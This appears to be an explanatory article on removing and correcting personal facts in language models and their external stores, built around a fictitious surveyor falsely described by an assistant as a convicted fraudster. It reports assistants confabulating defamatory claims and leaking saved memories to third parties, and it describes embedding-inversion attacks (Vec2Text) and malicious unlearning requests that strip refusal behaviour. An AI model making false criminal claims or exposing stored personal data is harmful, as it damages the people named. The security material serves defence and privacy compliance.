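# Removing and correcting facts in language models: weights, databases and how to check the result

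## Where a language model holds a fact, and what removing it can mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that start out random and are adjusted in training. During training, the model predicts the next token of a passage from a huge collection of text. Software then compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The weights come to hold facts as a by-product of this process, without anyone entering them. For example, the model makes smaller errors in predicting the word after "The capital of France is" once its weights favour "Paris".

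Information sometimes has to be removed from an AI system or corrected because it is private, false, out of date or dangerous. Suppose an AI assistant tells users that Ana Rovik, a fictitious surveyor, has a conviction for fraud, which is false, and also gives out her real home address. She asks the company that runs the assistant to correct the claim about the conviction and erase the address. Whether the company can do this by editing a file depends on where the assistant gets the information.

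### How firmly the weights hold a fact

A model usually learns little from seeing a sentence once. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers mixed invented facts into the training text of small models (360 million weights). Accuracy on those facts rose quickly over roughly the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Between exposures, the gain fades as the model trains on other text. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes this fading as a power law, in which the improvement in a fact's log probability shrinks quickly at first and then ever more slowly.

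The fading happens because the same weights serve everything the model does, which also matters for removal. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a mixture of mathematical tasks, withheld one rare task for a fixed number of steps and then brought it back in a burst. Narrow networks learned the rare task after each burst but lost it again once updates for the common tasks resumed. Wider networks kept more of it from one burst to the next. These were regression tasks, which are very different from facts, but the team saw a similar pattern when it added novel tasks to the training of real language models, where only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones. On this account, a model sees a frequent fact again before the effect of the last exposure has worn off.

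Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, some very broad and some very narrow, and checked more than 8,900 of the references. Quality rose along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of model size and the logarithm of the number of scholarly works on the topic. Across 16 models of conventional design, those two quantities explained 60% of the variance in quality. In their explanation, which uses the idea of superposition, a network has to represent far more facts than it has independent directions, so facts share directions and reading one out also picks up interference from others. More frequent facts have a stronger signal, and larger models have less interference because the typical overlap between two near-random directions shrinks as one over the square root of the number of dimensions. The data are consistent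 with this explanation but don't rule out others.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact in the training data strongly predicts correct recall, from early in training. The results in *LMEnt* (2025) suggest that other factors, such as the point in training when a fact first appears, also affect what a model learns and loses. Models can also memorize rare strings. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists a definition of memorization that covers a string an outsider can extract even though only a handful of training documents contain it, and gives a personal phone number as an example of the harm.

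How often a fact appears in the training data seems to affect how hard it is to remove. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as the rest, and then trained the models further to stop answering questions about chosen people. In one representative run, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both the frequent and the rare biographies. But when the models had to complete a sentence from a biography, details from the frequent ones survived better, by about 20 points. So if hundreds of pages repeat the fraud story and only one gives Ana's address, the story is probably harder to remove.

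### Why the weights have no row to delete

A database stores Ana's address as a value in a row. The row has a key, such as a customer number, which an operator can use to read, change or delete the value. Every query about her address goes through that row.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether a language model keeps one shared record of each fact. They followed 230 simple facts, such as capitals, official languages and company headquarters, through 105 saved stages in the training of a model with 7 billion weights. They asked for each fact in six formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank and multiple choice. If all formats drew on one shared record, a model that can produce a fact in one format should be able to produce it in any other format it has mastered. In 47.9% of the combinations that could test this, the model could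 not. They then searched finished models for small sets of components that matter to one fact in one format. In one model, on facts about official languages, switching off such a set cut accuracy by 29% to 89% in its own format, and by no more than 8% for the same fact in other formats or for other facts. A company could therefore change the weights until the model answers an open question about Ana's conviction correctly, and the model might still give the old answer to a multiple-choice question.

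In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied a model's layers, its successive stages of computation. They replaced the internal representation of a name, layer by layer, with that of a different name, and searched for a set of layers that still yielded the right answer but would no longer do so if any layer were removed. In Llama 3.1 8B, these sets averaged about six layers, counting the input layer. In 80.1% of cases, they also found an alternative set, usually deeper in the model, that yielded the right answer. It is unclear whether the model ever uses the alternative set in normal operation. Even so, an edit that disrupts the main set may leave the model able to retrieve the fact through the alternative.

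Some evidence points the other way. One line of research treats certain layers as key-value memories, and in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons tied to single entities. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, they found such a neuron for 131 of 200 well-known entities. Suppressing it damaged recall about that entity and left others nearly unaffected. For Barack Obama, a recall score fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The effect was weaker in the six other models they tried. Even when such a neuron exists, it seems to give access to everything the model holds about a person, so suppressing one for Ana would impair recall of her profession as well as her supposed conviction. Ana is also not famous enough for us to assume that she has one.

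### The other places where an assistant keeps text

A deployed assistant combines a model with other software. While answering, the model reads a context, which contains the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any text the other software adds. Some of that text comes from external stores, which are records kept outside the weights. A document index might hold a company's files or a set of web pages, and a saved memory holds notes about a user from earlier conversations. Retrieval software selects the records that look relevant, often by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text and are close together when the texts have similar meanings. A cache may keep finished answers for reuse, and logs record what people asked and what the assistant answered.

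These are ordinary records, and deleting one means the same as deleting any other computer record. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of storage and rate external stores strongest on permissions, deletion logs and provenance (the record of an item's sources). They rate weights weakest on audit and deletion.

Deleting a record from a store can leave behind summaries, embeddings and cached answers made from it. Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), describe a colleague whose friend borrowed his laptop and searched for the television show *Jeopardy!* The colleague's phone kept showing him news about the show even after he deleted the search from his history. Ana's address could likewise be in an indexed planning document, a cached answer and the weights at the same time, and a conversation with the assistant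 would not reveal which of them supplied it.

### Five outcomes that people call forgetting

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several operations that tend to share a name. Five of them cover most of what the company might do for Ana.

Deleting a source record removes a document from the training data. If the company removes a web page with the fraud story, the next model will not learn from that page, but the current model already has, and its weights do not change.

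Deleting a stored item removes something the assistant reads while answering, such as an index entry or a saved memory. If the address came from the index, deleting the entry and its copies immediately stops the assistant from giving it out, but this doesn't remove an address stored in the weights.

Suppression stops the assistant from stating something, but a determined user may still get it out of the model. A filter that blocks Ana's street name is suppression, and so is extra training that makes the model decline questions about where she lives. This may be enough for her address, as long as the block holds. It helps much less with the fraud claim, because declining to discuss whether she is a fraudster does not clear her name.

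Knowledge editing is the natural method for the fraud claim because it replaces one association with another, by changing the model's weights or a small added module. It suits the address poorly because an edit needs a new value to replace the old one, and a made-up address could send strangers to someone else's home. Xu and colleagues caution that an edit supports a claim of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for traces of the old association.

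Unlearning in the weights is meant to remove the influence of the training material itself, so that the model behaves as though it had never trained on it. This suits the address, but for the conviction it would at best leave the model with no information, and the model may then output a guess.

### The retrained reference model

The usual standard for successful unlearning is a model that never saw the material to be removed. The full training collection D consists of the forget set F, whose influence must be removed, and the retain set R, which is everything else. Training a model in the same way on R alone produces this standard, called the retrained reference model.

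Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the documents, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. The definition of exact unlearning therefore compares distributions and not single models. Write A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning procedure, which takes a trained model and a forget set and returns a new model. Unlearning is exact when

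distribution of U(A(D), F) = distribution of A(R).

Someone given a model from either side of that equation could only guess which side it came from. Xu and colleagues point out that agreement on a list of test questions is much weaker evidence.

Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions be close together. A common version from the privacy literature uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For any set of possible models, the probability that one procedure produces a model in that set must be at most e^ε times the probability that the other does, plus δ, and the same must hold with the procedures swapped. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, no outcome could be more than about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other.

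Wei and colleagues describe one definition of memorization with the same structure. It is the probability that a model gets an example right after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. Suppose nine in ten models trained on a certain page can complete Ana's address, and one in ten models trained without it can too. The page's memorization score is then 0.8, and successful unlearning should bring the success rate down to one in ten. A rate of zero would be a sign that something other than unlearning had happened.

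The standard goes back to Cao and Yang, who coined the term "machine unlearning". They scored a system by how often its predictions matched those of a retrained one. To make forgetting faster than retraining, they had models depend on the training data only through stored sums, so that they could remove a sample by subtracting its terms. They tested this on malware detectors, a spam filter and a recommendation engine. Training a language model leaves no such sums to subtract from.

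This standard fits Ana's requests poorly. If her address also appears on pages outside the forget set, the retrained model may still produce it, and she would see no change even from exact unlearning. The fraud claim may not appear in any document, because models can produce false statements that were not in their training data, for example by joining her name to another surveyor's trial. The forget set, F, would then be empty or contain only accurate reports about somebody else.

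### The dispute over the word

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers on language models overuse the term "machine unlearning". They would reserve it for dataset-defined deletion, where there is a precise forget set and the result should match, exactly or approximately, a model retrained without that set. They would use other names for refusals, edits, filters and the removal of "knowledge about X", because the goal of these methods is defined by a policy. For example, if a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, somebody has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital, since the training set doesn't settle this.

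The other main argument concerns abilities. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning that the developer had no right to use, and later has to make the model unlearn it. A model that refuses those particular problems but keeps its improved mathematics would pass a test of whether it repeats the material. Under the strict definition, it must also lose any improvement that a model retrained without the material would lack.

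Yoon and colleagues themselves set out a reasonable case for the broader usage. In many deployments the harm comes from exposure, so a system that reliably withholds an address has done what the person wanted. Retraining a frontier model for comparison is often too expensive, and the records that would define the forget set may not exist. The retrained model can also be the wrong target, since it may output a guess where its training data lacks evidence, or repeat the address from a page that stayed in that data. They reply that none of this changes what "unlearning" means. They say a developer who cannot retrain should name a substitute for the reference model or state that the goal is non-disclosure. They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as data unlearning and behaviour unlearning, if each qualifier came with its own guarantee and baseline. The survey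 by Xu and colleagues goes some way towards this by using "parametric unlearning" for changes to weights and "system-level unlearning" for coordinated removal from weights and stores.

The broader camp has the stronger case on what Ana needs. She asked for an assistant that does not slander her or give strangers her address, not for a model trained as if certain pages had never existed. The strict camp is right about what the company should tell her. "We have unlearned your address" could describe anything from an output filter to a full retraining. The company should instead say, "We deleted the index entry and its copies, the assistant now declines the question, and we did not change the weights." Ana can check at least part of that statement and see from it what could still go wrong.

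## Stating the request and finding every copy of the fact

Ana complains to the company that the assistant calls her a convicted fraudster and tells strangers where she lives. The engineers don't know whether the assistant may still mention her profession, or whether the request also covers backups and next year's model.

Xu and colleagues break a removal request into seven fields. The first four are the target, the authority behind the request, the granularity (such as one record or everything about a person) and the regime (a single request, a batch or a continuing stream). The other three are the boundary (the components where the removal must happen), the policy (what the company may keep and when the information may legitimately return) and the horizon (how long the removal must hold). The company should also write down what must stay. Otherwise an engineer could satisfy Ana's request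 by making the assistant refuse every question that contains her name.

| Field | Home address | Fraud conviction |
|---|---|---|
| What must go | The address in any wording or language, including hints that narrow it to one house | The claim that Ana has a conviction, in any question format |
| What must stay | Her profession and business contact details; her neighbours' information | Her profession; accurate reports of other surveyors' trials |
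| What replaces it | Nothing: the assistant declines | An accurate answer: there is no conviction |
| Authority | Ana, after an identity check; the privacy officer approves | The same, plus evidence such as a criminal-record certificate |
| Granularity and regime | One fact, single request | One fact, single request |
| Boundary | All stores, their copies, and the weights | The same |
| Policy | Users may type the address into their own chats, but the assistant may not save it | A new report of a conviction needs human review before the assistant repeats it |
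| Horizon | As long as the company runs the assistant, with a new check after each model change or index rebuild | The same |

The company needs the authority field because a removal request can do damage. A rival could pose as Ana, or a surveyor who really does have a conviction could try to erase the record of it. Xu and colleagues also cite attacks in which malicious requests made a model lose more than it should have, or removed its refusal behaviour. They therefore distinguish the person who asks, the party that approves and the operator who makes the change, although one party may hold several roles.

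The company can inspect and change only some of what falls inside the boundary. For instance, it cannot edit a copy that another firm holds. Under the scheme of Xu and colleagues, the boundary still includes that copy, so the company has to report it as unresolved and cannot drop it from the list to claim success.

### The rights behind the request

In the European Union, Ana can make these requests under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 16, which suits the fraud claim, gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. Article 17, which suits the address, gives them the right to have data erased on several grounds, for example when the company no longer needs the data or had no lawful basis for using them. A company normally has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex.

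The right to erasure has exceptions, including freedom of expression, legal obligations and legal claims. *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains that under the UK's version of the regulation, a company can refuse erasure if it relies on a legitimate interest that overrides the person's. It adds that this exemption does not apply to rectification if the person can prove that the data is inaccurate. So Ana's certificate could give her a stronger claim over the conviction than over the address.

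These rights apply to the weights only if the weights contain personal data, and regulators have disagreed about whether they do. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and keeps statistical relationships between them, which in the authority's view do not identify anyone. On this reading, Ana can make a request about the assistant's inputs and outputs, but not about the model itself.

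Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took a different position. It said in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that regulators must judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in its training data, it is insignificantly likely both that someone could extract that person's data from the model and that queries would produce the data, intentionally or not. Regulators should consider every means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. They should also consider direct access to the model, so a filter in the product is not enough to show that the model is anonymous.

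The EDPB has the better argument. An encoded file still contains an address if ordinary software can decode it, and weights likewise contain one if ordinary questions can retrieve it. The EDPB also notes that people may be able to extract inaccurate data that a model has inferred statistically, which fairly describes the fraud claim. Its opinion still leaves national regulators to choose measures that are appropriate, necessary and proportionate, and doesn't oblige a company to retrain whenever someone complains.

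California's rules are more explicit about models. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents rights to delete and correct personal information, and under an amendment in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. But the deletion right covers only information that a business collected from the person, and the act excludes much publicly available information, including lawfully available government records. If the assistant got Ana's address from a public planning document, either limit could defeat a request in California. The state also runs a platform through which residents can send one deletion request to all registered data brokers. That could stop a broker's file from bringing the address back, but it wouldn't remove the address from a trained model.

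### What regulators and courts have said about remedies

The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, a chapter of its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023), says that correcting or erasing personal data may be impossible without retraining the model or deleting it. This often-quoted sentence is about models that contain personal data by design, such as support vector machines, which keep some of their training examples in order to classify new ones. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) quotes it while discussing language models and describes it as draft guidance.

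A language model that has memorized an address fits better in the chapter's other category, models that leak data by accident. The ICO accepts that people may find it hard or impossible to see, correct or erase their data in these models. It adds that a company may be unable to tell whether a request has any basis unless the person brings evidence that the model reveals their data. Ana should therefore attach transcripts with the dates and her exact questions. Erasure from the training collection is simpler, because one person's data rarely matters to the purpose of training and the company is unlikely to have a good reason to refuse. Granting that request does not oblige the company to erase models already trained on the collection, unless they contain the data or someone could use them to infer it.

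The ICO took a firmer position in its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024). Developers had argued that retraining was impractical and that output filters should deal with correction and erasure. The ICO replied that filters may not be sufficient because they leave the data in the model. It expects organisations to be able to act on requests about the training data and, if the model contains personal data, about the model too. But developers had given it no clear, verifiable evidence of practical ways to do this, and most responses that mentioned machine unlearning treated it as theoretical.

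Both regulators returned to the subject in 2026. On 8 October, the ICO said that ten AI developers had changed their data practices (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The same day, it published expectations for developers of generative AI, which cover five topics, including individual rights (Jameson, *Mind the gap*). In July, the EDPB published a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* for consultation. A summary by the law firm Revera, *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, describes a duty of accuracy that extends to personal data in the trained model's later outputs. That duty would help Ana even if no training document contains the fraud claim.

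The draft also draws on case law about search engines. A search engine can remove a result for one person, and that person can check that it is gone. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects that a model's developer cannot remove one person's data and can only filter the output. "Cannot" is too strong, given knowledge editing and unlearning, but neither method gives Ana a check as easy as searching for her own name.

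Two complaints by noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, resemble hers. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. The second, in March 2025, concerned a Norwegian man. ChatGPT had falsely said that he murdered two of his children, alongside correct details such as his home town. It stopped making the claim after it gained access to web search, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. Retrieval had changed the answer, but this did not show whether the claim was still in the weights.

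Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, but the case offers little guidance on how to erase one fact from a model. It was mainly about the legal basis for training, transparency and age checks, and Xu and colleagues note that the decision was set aside after OpenAI challenged it in court.

Copyright courts have faced a similar question: whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights organisation. It held that a model from which simple prompts could extract song lyrics contained copies of those lyrics. The same month, the High Court in London held, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, that an image model which does not store copies of the training images is not itself an "infringing copy". Neither ruling interprets the right to erasure, but the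 Munich court's reasoning is close to the EDPB's because both depend on whether someone can extract the content. Ana can use the Munich ruling as an analogy if she can show the model producing her address.

### When the company has to keep a copy

A court can also forbid deletion. In 2025, a US court hearing newspapers' copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. According to a blog post by Cyberwerksuite, OpenAI later had to give the plaintiffs about 20 million de-identified logs, and the dispute concerned stored conversations, not the weights.

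Ana could create the same problem herself by suing over the assistant's fraud claim, because the logs containing it would be her evidence. The company should then move those logs to restricted storage that neither the assistant nor any training process can read. The specification should record why the logs are being held, who can open them and what event will end the hold. The company should also tell Ana that these copies remain, because saying it had deleted everything would be false.

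### The closure of a request

To find every copy, the company has to know where the information could have travelled. Xu and colleagues call the full set of places that a request must reach its closure. Simplified slightly, their definition is

closure = seed ∪ derived ∪ restoring.

The seed is everything that contains the target directly, such as a document with Ana's address. The derived part includes everything the system made from the seed, directly or indirectly. The restoring part includes anything that could bring the target back, such as a backup of the document.

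Suppose the assistant's index contains the planning document. Software splits the document into overlapping passages and computes an embedding for each. When a user asks about local surveyors, the model writes a summary that includes the address, and a cache keeps the answer. Deleting the document leaves the passages, embeddings, summary and cached answer in place. Even if the company deletes those too, restoring last week's backup can bring back the document, and the indexing software will then produce new passages and embeddings. Xu and colleagues call it "split forgetting" when information is removed from one place but still exposed in another.

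Backups also cause problems outside AI. European regulators reviewed the right to erasure in 2025 and found recurring difficulties with them, according to Zero Day Diary's *EDPB says right to erasure is still being undermined* (2026).

To find the items that fit the definition, the company needs provenance, a record of where each item came from. If nobody recorded which summaries came from the planning document, the company can search the summaries for the street name, but it cannot claim that its inventory is complete. Independent facts that point to the same house, such as a neighbour's description of it, belong to the closure only if the request includes them. Ana's specification covers hints that narrow the address to one house, so the company has to look for such facts as well.

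### Telling the weights from the stores

The company can begin by asking the assistant for Ana's address twice, once with retrieval on and once with it off. For the second test, the engineers must disable web search, the document index, saved memories and cached answers, and check that the operator's instructions don't contain the address. They should also bypass any output filter, because they can't tell from a blocked answer whether the weights contain the address.

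If the address appears only with retrieval on, a store probably supplied it. If it also appears with everything off, the weights can produce it, and deleting the document will not be enough. Its absence with retrieval off is weaker evidence, because the weights may still be able to produce it. Elhelo and colleagues found that a model may produce a fact in one question format and miss it in another, so the engineers should vary the format. They should also repeat each question, because the model picks its tokens partly by chance. If 2% of its answers contain the address, 20 attempts will all miss it about two-thirds of the time, and 200 attempts about 2% of the time.

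A correct answer can also be a guess. In a village with one main street, a model might name Ana's street without having learned anything about her. The engineers can estimate how often this happens by asking for the addresses of invented people in the same village. Xu and colleagues recommend this kind of control, using strings the model never learned, so that testers do not mistake a lucky guess for a recovered fact.

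Next, the engineers read the exact text that the retrieval software put into the model's input. Even if the address is there, the weights may hold it as well. To find out which source the assistant is using, the engineers can put a made-up address into a test copy of the document. If the assistant then gives the made-up address, its answer comes from the store, but if it still gives the real one, that address must come from the weights or another copy.

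The text retrieved for the fraud claim might be an accurate article about another surveyor's trial that quotes Ana as an expert. In that case, the company has no false record to delete and must correct the answer another way.

Ana can do only part of this herself. She can switch off memory and web search where the settings allow it, but she cannot see the model's full input, and the memory page may be incomplete. Jarin and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika using invented users with distinctive personal details. On average, the memory visible to users revealed about 20% less than the assistants had stored, and every assistant still leaked some details after deletion.

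### Searching the training data

If the weights can produce the address, the company should look for the training documents it came from, starting with a keyword search. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and its OLMoTrace tool finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and trillions of tokens of that data within seconds. For most commercial models, only the developer can run such a search.

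Exact matching misses abbreviated street names, translations, and addresses split across table cells, so the developer needs to search for several spellings, and for Ana's name together with the village. The matching pages are candidates for the forget set. A match does not prove that the model learned the address from that page, since a model usually learns little from one exposure, but the developer can still remove the page from the next training run.

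Training-data attribution tries to estimate which documents caused an answer. One family of methods uses influence functions, which approximate what would happen if the developer removed one document and trained again:

change in loss on the answer ≈ (1/n) · g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document).

Here n is the number of training documents. The loss is higher when the model assigns the answer a lower probability. Each g is a gradient, a list of how much a small change in each weight would alter the loss on the answer or the document. H describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. A large positive result means removing the document should make Ana's address less probable, so the document probably helped the model learn it.

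The formula assumes that training has settled at a well-behaved minimum, which isn't true of a large language model. The number of entries in H is the square of the number of weights, so every practical method uses a rough approximation of it. Duplicates can also lower the scores. If 300 pages repeat the fraud story, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page can get a low score even though together they explain the answer.

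A document can also influence an answer without containing the fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang and colleagues at Google tested their attribution method on a model with 8 billion weights. It was better than a standard keyword-ranking method at finding documents that affected the model's predictions, but worse at finding documents that stated the relevant fact. The developer should therefore build the deletion list for Ana's address mainly from keyword searches. Attribution may be more useful for the fraud claim, because it could find articles about the other surveyor that a search for Ana's name would miss.

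### The inventory for Ana's address

Other people may also have given the system Ana's address. For example, a client could have pasted an email containing it into a chat, and the assistant could have saved the address. Jarin and colleagues found that pasted text containing cues such as "remember" increased the amount of personal information that some assistants stored, by 25% for Copilot and 15% for Claude. In a separate test with Gemini, stored details ended up in emails to third parties at a rate of 31.9%. There can also be other copies of the conversations themselves. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI has had contractors review real ChatGPT conversations, and that switching off the setting that allows training on chats does not withdraw eligible chats from before the change.

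The inventory below covers the address as the company might find it in a typical assistant.

| Place | Part of the closure | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Planning document and its older versions in the index | Seed | Search for spelling variants; open every version |
| Passages and summaries | Derived | Follow provenance records; search the text |
| Embeddings, index entries and replicas | Derived | Look up the document's identifier; run test queries |
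| Cached answers | Derived | Search the cache; ask reworded questions |
| Operator's instructions and example answers | Seed | Read the full input to the model |
| Users' saved memories and profiles, including hidden ones | Seed or derived | Search the underlying store, not only the page that users see |
| Chat logs and reviewers' copies | Seed or derived | Search by name and address; note any legal hold |
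| Emails and files that the assistant created | Derived | Check tool logs; list the recipients |
| Training collection and queued training data | Seed and restoring | Keyword search with variants |
| Weights of the current model and any added modules | Derived | Ask with all stores off, in several formats |
| Earlier saved models, compressed versions, and models trained on this one's answers | Derived and restoring | Check the model register; repeat the questions on each |
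| Backups and index snapshots | Restoring | Check dates and retention periods |
| Source website, data brokers and web search providers | Seed and restoring | Search the live web; contact the owners |
| Complaint file, blocklist and test questions | Created by the removal work | Restrict access; set an expiry date |

The last row is easy to miss. A filter needs some representation of the address to block it, and a test needs the correct address to recognise it in an answer. Replacing the address with an ordinary hash, a fixed code computed from the text, gives limited protection because someone could compute the codes for every address in the village and compare them. The company should encrypt these records and keep them out of the assistant's index and future training data.

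If another organisation holds a copy, the company can send it a request and record the reply. Xu and colleagues warn that an acknowledgement of the request does not verify removal. If the planning authority has a legal duty to publish its document, the company should block its crawler from that page and mark the outside copy as unresolved. It should do this before it cleans the index, or the next crawl could bring the address back.

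## Deleting and correcting a fact in an external store

With the inventory complete and its crawler blocked from the planning authority's page, the company can start cleaning its stores, beginning with the document and moving on to everything made from it: passages, embeddings, index entries, cached answers and saved answers. This may take days, and any remaining copy can still put Ana's address into an answer. *Your AI System Needs a Deletion Path* (Demir, 2026) therefore advises software teams to stop serving the content first, then track the clean-up in each store, retry whatever fails and show unfinished work to the engineers responsible. The company can first add a temporary filter on Ana's address and a rule that makes retrieval skip the planning document.

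### The document and its passages

The planning document probably contains other information that people need, such as the decision on a neighbouring site, so the company can redact the address instead of deleting the whole file. It has to remove the address from every stored version and from any plain text that software extracted from the file. Drawing a black box over a line in a PDF can leave the words underneath. To check the result, an engineer opens each version and searches the extracted text for every spelling of the address.

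The passages overlap, so the same address can appear in two of them. If an engineer deletes only the passage retrieved for a test question, the assistant may retrieve the other one next time. It is safer to delete every passage with the document's identifier and produce new ones from the redacted text. The engineer then searches the new passages for the street name and the house number separately.

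A background job can undo this work. If a job read the old document before the redaction and is still waiting in a queue, it will write the old passages back when it runs. Demir advises that such jobs must not undo deletions, which means each job has to check a list of deleted items before it writes anything. The engineer should repeat the search once the queue is empty.

### What an embedding gives away

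An attacker who steals an embedding can try to recover the original text by looking for a text whose embedding matches. The best-known method, Vec2Text, works in rounds. In each round, one model proposes a text, software computes its embedding, and a correction model revises the text using the difference between that embedding and the stolen one. According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), Vec2Text uses repeated rounds because earlier methods failed to reconstruct text in a single step.

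Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted Vec2Text to commercial embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, roughly the length of a name and postal address. The attack reconstructed 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small embeddings, ignoring differences in capitalization and in spacing at the start and end. They tested only this attack and did not measure how often it recovers sensitive details such as addresses. Passages in a document index are also usually longer than the texts they tested.

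*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares several methods for reconstructing text from embeddings and finds that all of them need either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. Access is often easy to get because many embedding models are public or for sale. One recent method, Zero2Text, needs no leaked pairs or training, only the ability to query the embedding model.

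The company should therefore treat an embedding of Ana's address as a copy of the address. It deletes the old embeddings and computes new ones from the redacted passages. To check the deletion, an engineer looks up the old identifiers, which should return nothing. The engineer can also search the store with a sentence that contains the address and read the text behind the closest matches.

### Why an index marks an entry before removing it

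A vector index finds the stored embeddings closest to a question without comparing the question to all of them. Most indexes do this with a graph. Each embedding is a node with links to some of its neighbours, and a search follows these links towards the question. *MERIT* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that deletion is awkward in such a graph because each node stores only its outgoing links. When the company deletes the node for Ana's passage, the index has no list of the nodes that link to it, so the software has to find and repair them. Otherwise, searches for unrelated passages may lose part of their route. On a dataset of ten million embeddings, three existing methods took about 2 to 14 times as long to delete an entry as to insert one.

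Many databases therefore mark an entry as deleted, hide it from search results and remove it later. *Optimizer*, a documentation page for the Qdrant database, gives example settings under which the clean-up of a segment (a section of the index) starts only when the segment has at least 1,000 entries and more than 20% of them are marked. A segment with 100,000 passages would need more than 20,000 deletions, and Ana's request might add two. Other maintenance, such as merging small segments, also removes marked entries, but it may not reach hers soon. Weaviate's *vector index* documentation describes a similar arrangement, in which the database cleans up its deletion markers periodically and the clean-up can take longer as the index grows.

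Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, examined what stays on disk in the meantime. They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia texts into each of three systems, deleted 500 and tried to read the files directly. In ChromaDB, all 500 deleted embeddings were still there and almost identical to the originals. The type of FAISS index they used has no delete function, so an application built on it can only hide entries. They could not read Weaviate's files, but these grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. This growth is weaker evidence, since the periodic clean-up may not have run yet.

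They then applied Vec2Text to deleted embeddings of 98 biographies of living people and recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the locations. Some of these could be lucky guesses or matches to records that were still live. In a stricter test with 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere else in the live data, they recovered something from nine. In invented clinical records, they recovered about half of the patients' surnames but no dates of birth or record numbers. They recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until they trained the correction model on medical text. Recovering a house number is probably more like recovering a record number than a place name, so an attacker using this method might learn Ana's village but not her house number.

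This attack requires access to the raw files, such as through a storage breach or a dishonest administrator. Marking the entry as deleted is enough to keep it out of the assistant's search results, but the company should not tell Ana that it has erased the address until the database has rewritten the files. The company may be able to force a rewrite. For instance, changing certain index settings in Qdrant makes it rebuild every segment that used the old settings, although this can take a long time in a large collection.

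Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key. In their tests, this reduced recovery to zero and took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings. This works only if the key is gone, and they warn that an ordinary deletion in SQLite, a common small database, can leave the key readable on disk. It also can't protect a backup that already contains the unencrypted embeddings, so the company would have to encrypt embeddings when it first stores them and keep the keys somewhere else.

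### Caches, saved answers and backups

Some caches return a stored answer only when a user repeats a question exactly. Others compare embeddings and reuse an answer for any question that is similar enough. If the cache records which documents each answer came from, the company can delete the answers that used the planning document. Otherwise it can empty the cache, which only makes the assistant slower and more expensive for a while. Xu and colleagues recommend testing with a warm cache, one that has filled up again. The engineer should ask each test question at least twice, because the second answer may come from the cache.

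Saved answers can last much longer in conversation histories, files the assistant wrote, or the tools developers use to trace errors. Demir points out that a trace may contain entire paragraphs of the original document. The company has to redact the address in each of these places, except where users typed it into their own chats, which Ana's specification allows. It should also delete any summary or profile built from an answer before it was redacted, and then make a new one.

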